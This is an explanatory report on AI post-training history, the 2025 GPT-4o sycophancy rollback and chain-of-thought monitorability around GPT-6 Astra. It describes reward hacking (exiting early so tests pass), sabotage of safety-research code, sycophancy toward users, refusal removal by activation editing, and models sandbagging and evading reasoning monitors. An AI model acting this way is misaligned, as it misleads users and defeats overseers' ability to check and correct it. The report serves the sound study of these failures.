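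In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities hardly differed from those of earlier models on standard benchmarks, but people found it easier to use. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

That history also shaped the safety checks. Staff and outside testers tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, but Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team did not treat it as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already public. Schulman said they went ahead because limited tests showed ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than existing models. Comparing a model with its predecessors is reasonable when the audience stays the same, but ChatGPT's audience became much larger. According to a press account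 quoted by Willison (2023), some of OpenAI's safety staff did not notice the launch. Among employees who knew of it and bet on the number of users in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and, by UBS's estimate, 100 million a month by January.

### Whether the research sped up the race

OpenAI soon signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft, and some people who feared advanced AI began to blame RLHF for speeding it up. Paul Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), arguing that researchers needed to build a basic method before they could study how it fails. He added that more ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to check alone, would use the same components. He also thought RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' income,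 because training on good examples worked nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off competition between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's effect to its free and simple chat window, stronger underlying models, and a public that had not noticed how much language models had improved.

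OpenAI had sold two models that allow a rough comparison of these training methods. It trained text-davinci-002 on written examples and on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But the models may also have differed in their pretraining data, and tests on ordinary requests reveal little about how a chatbot responds to people trying to embarrass its owner.

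Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to provide that evidence in February 2023 when it insulted and threatened users. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it on examples but had not used RLHF, and called the result commercially unviable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since other models without RLHF did not share some of its faults. The case would support Habryka's argument if the guess was right, but nobody in the debate had Microsoft's training records.

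The two men disagreed less about the amount of harm. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures were guesses about the whole ChatGPT launch, so RLHF's share must be smaller.

Critics also argued that RLHF hides problems by teaching a model to look good to raters. Christiano agreed that some bad behaviour looks fine to them. But he replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF to study the underlying faults, and that companies without it would hide the same faults with cruder fixes.

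Later work gives the critics some support. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues largely stopped 13 open-weight chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single pattern from the models' internal activity. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such results come from particular models and do not show that post-training changes only a model's style, or that safety is just an added filter. The results do show that outsiders can sometimes remove a safeguard without much effect on the rest of the model, which is a serious weakness once a developer has published the model's parameters.

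### Whether companies would have found it anyway

One critic argued to Christiano that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if companies would not have, the researchers gave the industry a capability it would have lacked. Christiano replied that most research matters because it gets something done sooner or better. He also thought that any harm from faster progress had to be weighed against the benefits.

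Much of the method existed before OpenAI took it up. Engineers had long trained search engines on comparisons between results, and Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to that work. Other researchers had been training simple programs on human preferences since at least 2011. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had published the penalty for drifting from the starting model in 2017, and in 2019 they used it to train a chatbot on people's reactions. The same year, Florian Böhm and colleagues independently trained a summariser on human ratings.

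Habryka's best counterargument was that when ChatGPT appeared, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many former OpenAI employees had joined. DeepMind had in fact described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months earlier. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early safety work on language models, co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow is not evidence that a company without ties to OpenAI had arrived at RLHF on its own.

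Companies would very probably have adopted RLHF or something close to it within a few years, because it improved products at little cost. Safety researchers seem to have brought it forward, perhaps by a year or two, and to have shown that it worked on large models. That is a real influence on timing, but it doesn't show that companies will prioritize safety when it costs them money.

### Written rules in place of raters

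RLHF requires people to read a lot of unpleasant text, and no one can tell from thousands of ratings which principle a model should follow. Raters who are worried about harm may also teach the model to refuse too much. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, which replaces people's judgments of harm with a short list of written principles.

The model first answers harmful requests. It then criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, rewrites it, and is trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and judges which better fits a principle. Those judgments, together with people's judgments of helpfulness, are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. In Anthropic's tests, the resulting assistant was less harmful than one trained with ordinary RLHF. It was also less evasive, because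 it explained its objections to a request instead of just declining.

Constitutional AI also suited the company that adopted it, because it saved money on raters and produced a less annoying assistant. It made the company's choices easier to inspect as well. The principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 drew on sources as varied as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Readers could dispute those choices, which they could not do with a file of anonymous ratings. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that gives reasons for its rules.

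OpenAI developed its own versions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Tong Mu and colleagues had a model check whether answers met specific conditions, such as declining without judging the user, and added the results to the usual reward for helpfulness. This approach scored 97.1 on a 100-point measure that counts both unsafe answers and needless refusals as errors, compared with 91.7 for a baseline using human feedback. Later that year, OpenAI described "deliberative alignment", which teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to consult them before answering. OpenAI reported that its o1 model became harder to trick into unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

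### Answers that a computer can check

The next big change in post-training came from efforts to make models more capable. When a program can check the answers, developers can train a model on millions of attempts without asking people to judge them. OpenAI trained o1 to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training method with its R1 model.

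DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. With this kind of training, an experimental version of R1 went from solving 15.6% of problems on a 2024 mathematics competition to solving 71.0%.

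Training a model to reason rewards correct answers, whether or not the model would also help someone make a weapon. This training can therefore weaken safeguards that a developer added earlier, as *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes, and restoring them can reduce the model's ability to reason. The training can also change what models write while they reason, which affects how easily people can monitor them.

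Checks have loopholes too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit early so the tests appeared to pass. It then began to misbehave in unrelated settings, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research.

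Ordinary RLHF only partly fixed this: the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent, which is close to what the critics of 2023 had feared. A stranger remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating mostly stopped leading to other misbehaviour. Anthropic said it had begun using this technique to train Claude. The company had little reason to hesitate, since changing a few lines of instructions costs almost nothing and customers don't want code that only appears to work.

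### The alignment tax in 2026

Researchers now often call the loss a "safety tax" when safety training makes a model worse at reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it precisely. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, then

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), or zero if performance does not fall

The size of the "safety tax", the loss of capability caused by safety training, depends heavily on the method. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, who popularised the term in 2025, found that training a reasoning model on short, direct refusals reduced its average reasoning accuracy by about 31%. Safety examples that included some reasoning reduced it by about 7%, but they also did less to prevent harmful answers. Training a model to refuse quickly may make it less likely to reason through problems.

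*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes some of the loss to safety examples written by people or other models, which can differ from the way a model normally reasons. It proposes rewriting the examples in a style closer to the model's own. *ThinkSafe* has the model generate the examples itself, and reports a better balance of safety and reasoning on models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. During safety training, other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* applies reinforcement learning with automatic checks to safety, using requests of moderate difficulty. Developers adopted this technique to improve capability, but it may also help repair the damage it does.

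Developers can also intervene earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added artificial stories of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The share of test questions on which the model chose a misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%, with a marginal effect on general abilities. They recommend that safety researchers design methods to fit into existing training, because companies are more likely to adopt a method that is easy to add and leaves capabilities intact. Ouyang and colleagues drew much the same lesson in 2022. The advice is sensible, but it also means that commercial pressure can shape a safety method before any company has seen it.

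There is no single figure for the tax today. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that studies measure different aspects of it, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises. Most public measurements come from researchers who add safety training to a finished open-weight model. Frontier developers can mix safety and capability training from the start, which probably lowers the tax, but they rarely publish results for the same model with and without its safety training.

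## Pre-release testing and the GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT followed OpenAI's written guidelines. In spring 2025, OpenAI began scoring answers from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when the model should correct them.

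### Four days in April

OpenAI updates ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update changed how the company used feedback, memory and recent data, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

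OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' clicks scores them 0.4 and 0.7. If clicks have 10% of the weight, the honest answer gets the higher total reward, 0.58 to 0.52. If they have 30%, the flattering answer does, 0.56 to 0.54, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

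The model then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious people, plus topics such as suicide | No test for flattery |
| Hands-on use by experts | Whether the model behaves sensibly in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
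| Live trial on a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |

The last of these is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial were also more likely to come back each day.

Staff had been discussing flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, but nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. The testers were still uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because the other test results were good.

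OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* highlights a conversation in which ChatGPT praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes an example from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and received "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

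OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to test for flattery before each release, rely more on hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the live trial had good results. That promise would be the hardest to keep, since it means holding back a version that customers prefer.

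### What researchers had found in 2023

Eighteen months earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, a model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

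The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, looked for the cause in 15,000 of the company's human comparisons. They had a language model label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how strongly each feature affected people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how strongly that feature affects the preference, and σ converts the total into a probability, as it does in a reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of approval. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

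Reinforcement learning can magnify a difference of even six points. With a penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, a preference of 56% to 44% could multiply the odds of the favoured answer by more than 160,000. The increase is much smaller in real models, partly because raters also reward qualities that flattering answers often lack.

Sharma and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The flattering answer usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input reduced its bias towards flattery.

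Later work complicates the claim that human ratings are to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished deserved from undeserved agreement in three public sets of ratings. Raters favoured agreeable answers only slightly, and often in cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or personal claims, the results depended on who did the rating. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while annotators recruited in five countries for another dataset favoured the less agreeable answer by 2 points. The people who give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT resemble the Chatbot Arena visitors much more than the recruited annotators.

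### Do people want to be flattered?

Raters usually judge conversations about someone else's life, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who had something at stake. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

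In the first of two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI's verdict. In the second, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a flattering or a non-flattering version.

| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
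| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

In the imagined conflicts, the non-flattering answer told people they were wrong, so the experiment compared opposite verdicts, not degrees of warmth. Stated intentions to return are also weaker evidence than actual visits. But the results held up in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which expanded the work to three experiments with 2,405 people. The Decoder reported that the effect was no weaker when the AI used a neutral, machine-like tone or when people were told that the answer came from an AI. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the flattering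 and non-flattering versions as equally objective, so they could hardly have corrected for the difference.

The best evidence on the other side is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a study by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). In it, 1,500 people made choices in 30 tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. About 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. In a survey, 82% of experts had expected the gap to widen.

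The researchers also instructed some chatbots to flatter more, which raised the supporting share to 77% and removed most of the convergence. Users rated these chatbots slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same one again. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that companies may already supply about as much flattery as people want.

The two sets of results are compatible if how much people want flattery depends on the subject. Someone estimating a stock price wants a good answer, while someone who has quarrelled with a sister may want support for their side. ChatGPT uses the same model for both, and a company that averages their ratings won't see where flattery does harm.

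### Why a live trial can approve a harmful update

An A/B test can stop a bad update only if the fault lowers the metrics that the company tracks. Invented facts and broken code usually lower them. Flattery can raise satisfaction and return visits while harming the user or people the data doesn't cover, such as a relative who never gets an apology from the user.

A larger test measures user approval more accurately, but it also makes a company that relies on approval more likely to choose a flattering model by mistake. Suppose 70% of users approve of the old version and 71% approve of a more flattering one. With 1,000 users in each group, chance differences are large enough that the flattering version comes out ahead only about 69% of the time. With 100,000 in each group, it comes out ahead almost every time.

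Tracking users for longer, as OpenAI promised, would identify those who grow tired of the praise but miss those who come to depend on it, because they may remain satisfied for years. To identify them, a company needs a separate measure, such as the share of false claims that a model endorses, and a rule that a bad result on that measure can outweigh the model's popularity with users.

### Months, then days

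Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Windows Central noted that testers of GPT-4 had up to six months, and that one of them said some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released that April, had less than a week. One of them blamed demand for the model and called the haste "reckless", in a passage quoted in Swan's *Safety Versus Profits*. METR had three weeks with an earlier version of o3 and wrote that a more thorough evaluation would probably reveal more.

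OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less with slow work such as retraining a model on hazardous material to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had reportedly done such retraining only with older, weaker models.

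The first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, had drawn similar complaints. Staff had expected the model to pass its evaluations for catastrophic risks, and testers squeezed these into a single week despite objections from employees, according to a Washington Post article republished in the Sun Journal. A member of the team responsible told the Post that this was "just not the best way to do it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*. Other testing took much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outsiders tried to make the model misbehave between early March and late June, although the last six weeks came after the launch.

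These reports are good evidence that launch dates constrained testing. They do not explain the flattery, because extra weeks of the same tests would have produced the same good scores. Time to investigate the expert testers' unease might have helped.

### Protests, retirement and lawsuits

OpenAI kept its promise to test for flattery. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model gave flattering answers to under 6% of prompts meant to invite them, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that reducing flattery can lower users' satisfaction.

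OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, and many users were furious. Some described losing a friend. Others disliked GPT-5's curt answers or the loss of choice, so the protest was not simply a demand for flattery. About a day later, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. Within about a week, the company made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI had withdrawn the 25 April version of GPT-4o months earlier, so the protesting users missed a different version.

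OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying customers could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying customers. Even so, retiring the model harmed OpenAI far less than it would have the previous summer.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died two weeks before the flattery update, so the case concerns GPT-4o's behaviour before that change. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides, and they described the model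 as dangerously sycophantic.

Character.AI had faced such claims since 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's death proceed, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, which meant losing some of its most devoted users.

### What changed the practice

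Research did not change OpenAI's release checks before April 2025. A competitor had published a warning about flattery and a set of tests for it, and OpenAI's own rules discouraged it, but none of this led to a test that could stop a launch. Public ridicule and complaints prompted OpenAI to act within three days, after eighteen months in which the research had not. Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. The research mattered more afterwards, when developers had a reason to use its methods for measuring flattery.

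The lawsuits came too late to explain the rollback, but they could have influenced what OpenAI did next. It announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for new models. Press coverage added to the pressure and drew lawyers' attention. A New York Times article about users who had become delusional prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. Liability probably had its clearest effect at Character.AI, which gave up users, although regulators were also pressing that company.

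How much models have improved depends on the measure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models released up to early 2026 and found rates of undeserved agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%, with Anthropic's Claude models near the low end. A developer can therefore nearly eliminate undeserved agreement, at least on this kind of test. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, so the memory features that companies promote could undo some of the progress.

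*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average flattery score for Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which was not significantly better than Gemini 2.0. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 further models, including several from autumn 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Developers seem to have reduced the crude praise that embarrassed OpenAI more than the subtler tendency to take the user's side.

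The commercial incentive also remains. According to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Altman declared the "code red" that December, he called in a memo for better use of user signals to increase ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI was returning to the kind of data that had contributed to the April failure, though it now had a test for flattery.

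## Readable reasoning and the design of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI could write a test for flattery because flattery is visible in a model's answers. Some faults are harder to test for because a model that does badly on an exam on purpose, for example, gives the same wrong answers as one that doesn't know the material. Since late 2024, developers have also been able to look for evidence in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Safety researchers at rival companies jointly asked the industry to protect this evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which gave overseers less readable reasoning to examine.

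### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, one after another. Its depth is the number of steps it can take in a row. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a reasoning model to a person who writes down their working on a hard maths problem. The model gets as far as it can in one pass, writes a note, and reads the note on the next pass. These notes are its chain of thought.

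A model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in a row before it must produce a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can take up to 100,000 steps in a row, but after every 100 steps the chain runs through a token that people can read. On a problem that needs thousands of steps in a row, some of the work has to appear in the text.

Readable reasoning isn't guaranteed to be honest or complete. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's main reason for relying on it anyway: if training rewards only the outcome and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. A developer that rewarded respectable-looking reasoning would lose this advantage, because the model could learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it went on to do.

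When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to keep the reasoning free from pressure to look presentable. Hiding it also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on it, which he calls a secondary reason. Since both reasons favoured hiding it, we can infer little from the decision about how much each one mattered.

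OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and answers. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

### What researchers from rival companies asked for

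In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Pachocki, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, were among the co-authors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

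Korbak and colleagues distinguished between reasoning that a model must write down, because the task is too long to do in one pass, and reasoning that it doesn't need to write down but tends to anyway. The next round of training can change that tendency. They warned that developers could damage both kinds by rewarding the reasoning text itself, by training so hard on outcomes that the text drifts away from ordinary language, or by adopting an architecture that lets a model reason in internal numbers, which is called latent reasoning.

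They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They did not ask anyone to rule out an architecture or agree on a minimum score. That probably made it easier for people from competing companies to sign, but it left each company to decide how much monitorability it would give up for a better model.

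Measuring and reporting cost little. Within five months, OpenAI had built a set of tests, in which one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, tries to work out something about what it did. In some of them, testers slip a hint into a problem and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), score the monitor with

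g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and correctly clears 80% of innocent runs scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores zero, because it clears none of the innocent ones. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code so that other developers could run the same tests (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

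Preserving monitorability could cost much more, because latent reasoning might make a better or cheaper product.

### Recurrent depth

In an ordinary model, numbers pass through each layer once for every token. In a model with recurrent depth, they pass through some layers several times before the model produces the token. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer, after the transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models.

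Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested the idea in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which Korbak and colleagues cited in their warning. The paper's model had eight distinct layers, with two at the start, four in a repeatable block and two at the end. Running the block 32 times gave it an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Its performance on reasoning tests improved with more repetitions, without extra parameters or text.

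Looping saves memory because the stored model is smaller, and it saves computation when the model needs to write fewer tokens. It doesn't reduce the computation per token, since every pass through a layer takes computation. A hypothetical 60-layer model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem uses 120,000 layer-passes. If it runs 20 of those layers twice, each token takes 80 passes. If the extra depth lets it solve the problem in 1,200 tokens, the total falls by 20% to 96,000. At 1,500 tokens, the total would be the same as without looping.

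The same change leaves an overseer with 40% less text to read. The remaining text may also be less informative, because the model can do more computation between one word and the next.

Customers would welcome the saving. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. A developer could in principle go much further and let a model pass its internal numbers along indefinitely without turning them into words, which researchers call reasoning in "neuralese". Putting reasoning into words limits how much information the model can pass along, because a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers inside the model. A company that removed this limit completely might get a more capable model whose reasoning nobody could read.

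### A leak two days before launch

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique to improve Astra's performance, and that models using it would show less of their thinking. An unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth.

Greenblatt wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He thought that Astra probably still relied on written reasoning, though less than before, and he most feared that OpenAI would keep adding loops. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors could copy the technique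 and take it further.

Pachocki replied within about four hours that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, Astra included, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra is hard to monitor*, 2026). He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He agreed that monitorability was getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to architectural changes. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, welcomed the clarification and urged companies to go no further. The AI researcher known as xuan had already argued that a small amount of looping resembles adding more layers, which developers have done for years without protest.

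OpenAI has confirmed less about the architecture than much of the argument assumed.

| Question | What The Information reported | What OpenAI or its staff said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does Astra use recurrent depth? | Yes, according to an unnamed person | Pachocki did not deny it, and researchers said the company had limited its use |
| How much can Astra do between written tokens? | No figure | Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's |
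| Did the technique make Astra harder to monitor? | It makes such models reveal less of their thinking | Monitorability fell, but not because of the architecture |
| Did OpenAI intend Astra to write less? | The technique was meant to improve performance | No |

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) adds that OpenAI disputed The Information's report. A week after that report, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described Astra's architecture as a matter of rumour. Astra probably uses some recurrence, since OpenAI's staff argued about how much it used and what effect it had, when they could have ended the dispute by denying that it used any. But the company has not published the design.

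Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is reassuring about the architecture. GPT-4 could not do much in a single pass, and a model with at most twice its depth is still far from neuralese. But depth limits only the number of steps a model can take in a pass, and a better-trained model can do much more with each step.

### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a long report on its safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card prominently states that monitorability had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. It also includes results from UK AISI, which tested Astra before release.

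| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed instructions about the wording of its reasoning, for 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught by reading the reasoning, when testers told the model to avoid detection (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

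The top row measures how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure might be inflated if some of the problems had appeared in its training data. The next two rows measure how well a model can control its reasoning text. A low score is better for oversight, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Six months earlier, OpenAI had found that its models had little of this control.

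In ordinary tests, where nobody asked the models to hide anything, a monitor that read their reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra tended to write less and leave out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two kinds of test. A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but one that saw everything generally did worse.

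The results in the bottom row come from a test in which OpenAI told both models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, so they show what Astra can do when instructed rather than what it tends to do. But in another test, the monitor caught less of Astra's rule-breaking when testers merely mentioned that the monitor was reading the reasoning. OpenAI did not see this effect with Sol.

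OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a difficult task forced it to write down. When testers gave it hard maths problems to solve secretly during other work, a monitor with full access detected this every time. The company inferred that the danger may be mostly limited to harmful acts that need little reasoning. Mowshowitz objected that the text a model needs to write down may not look suspicious.

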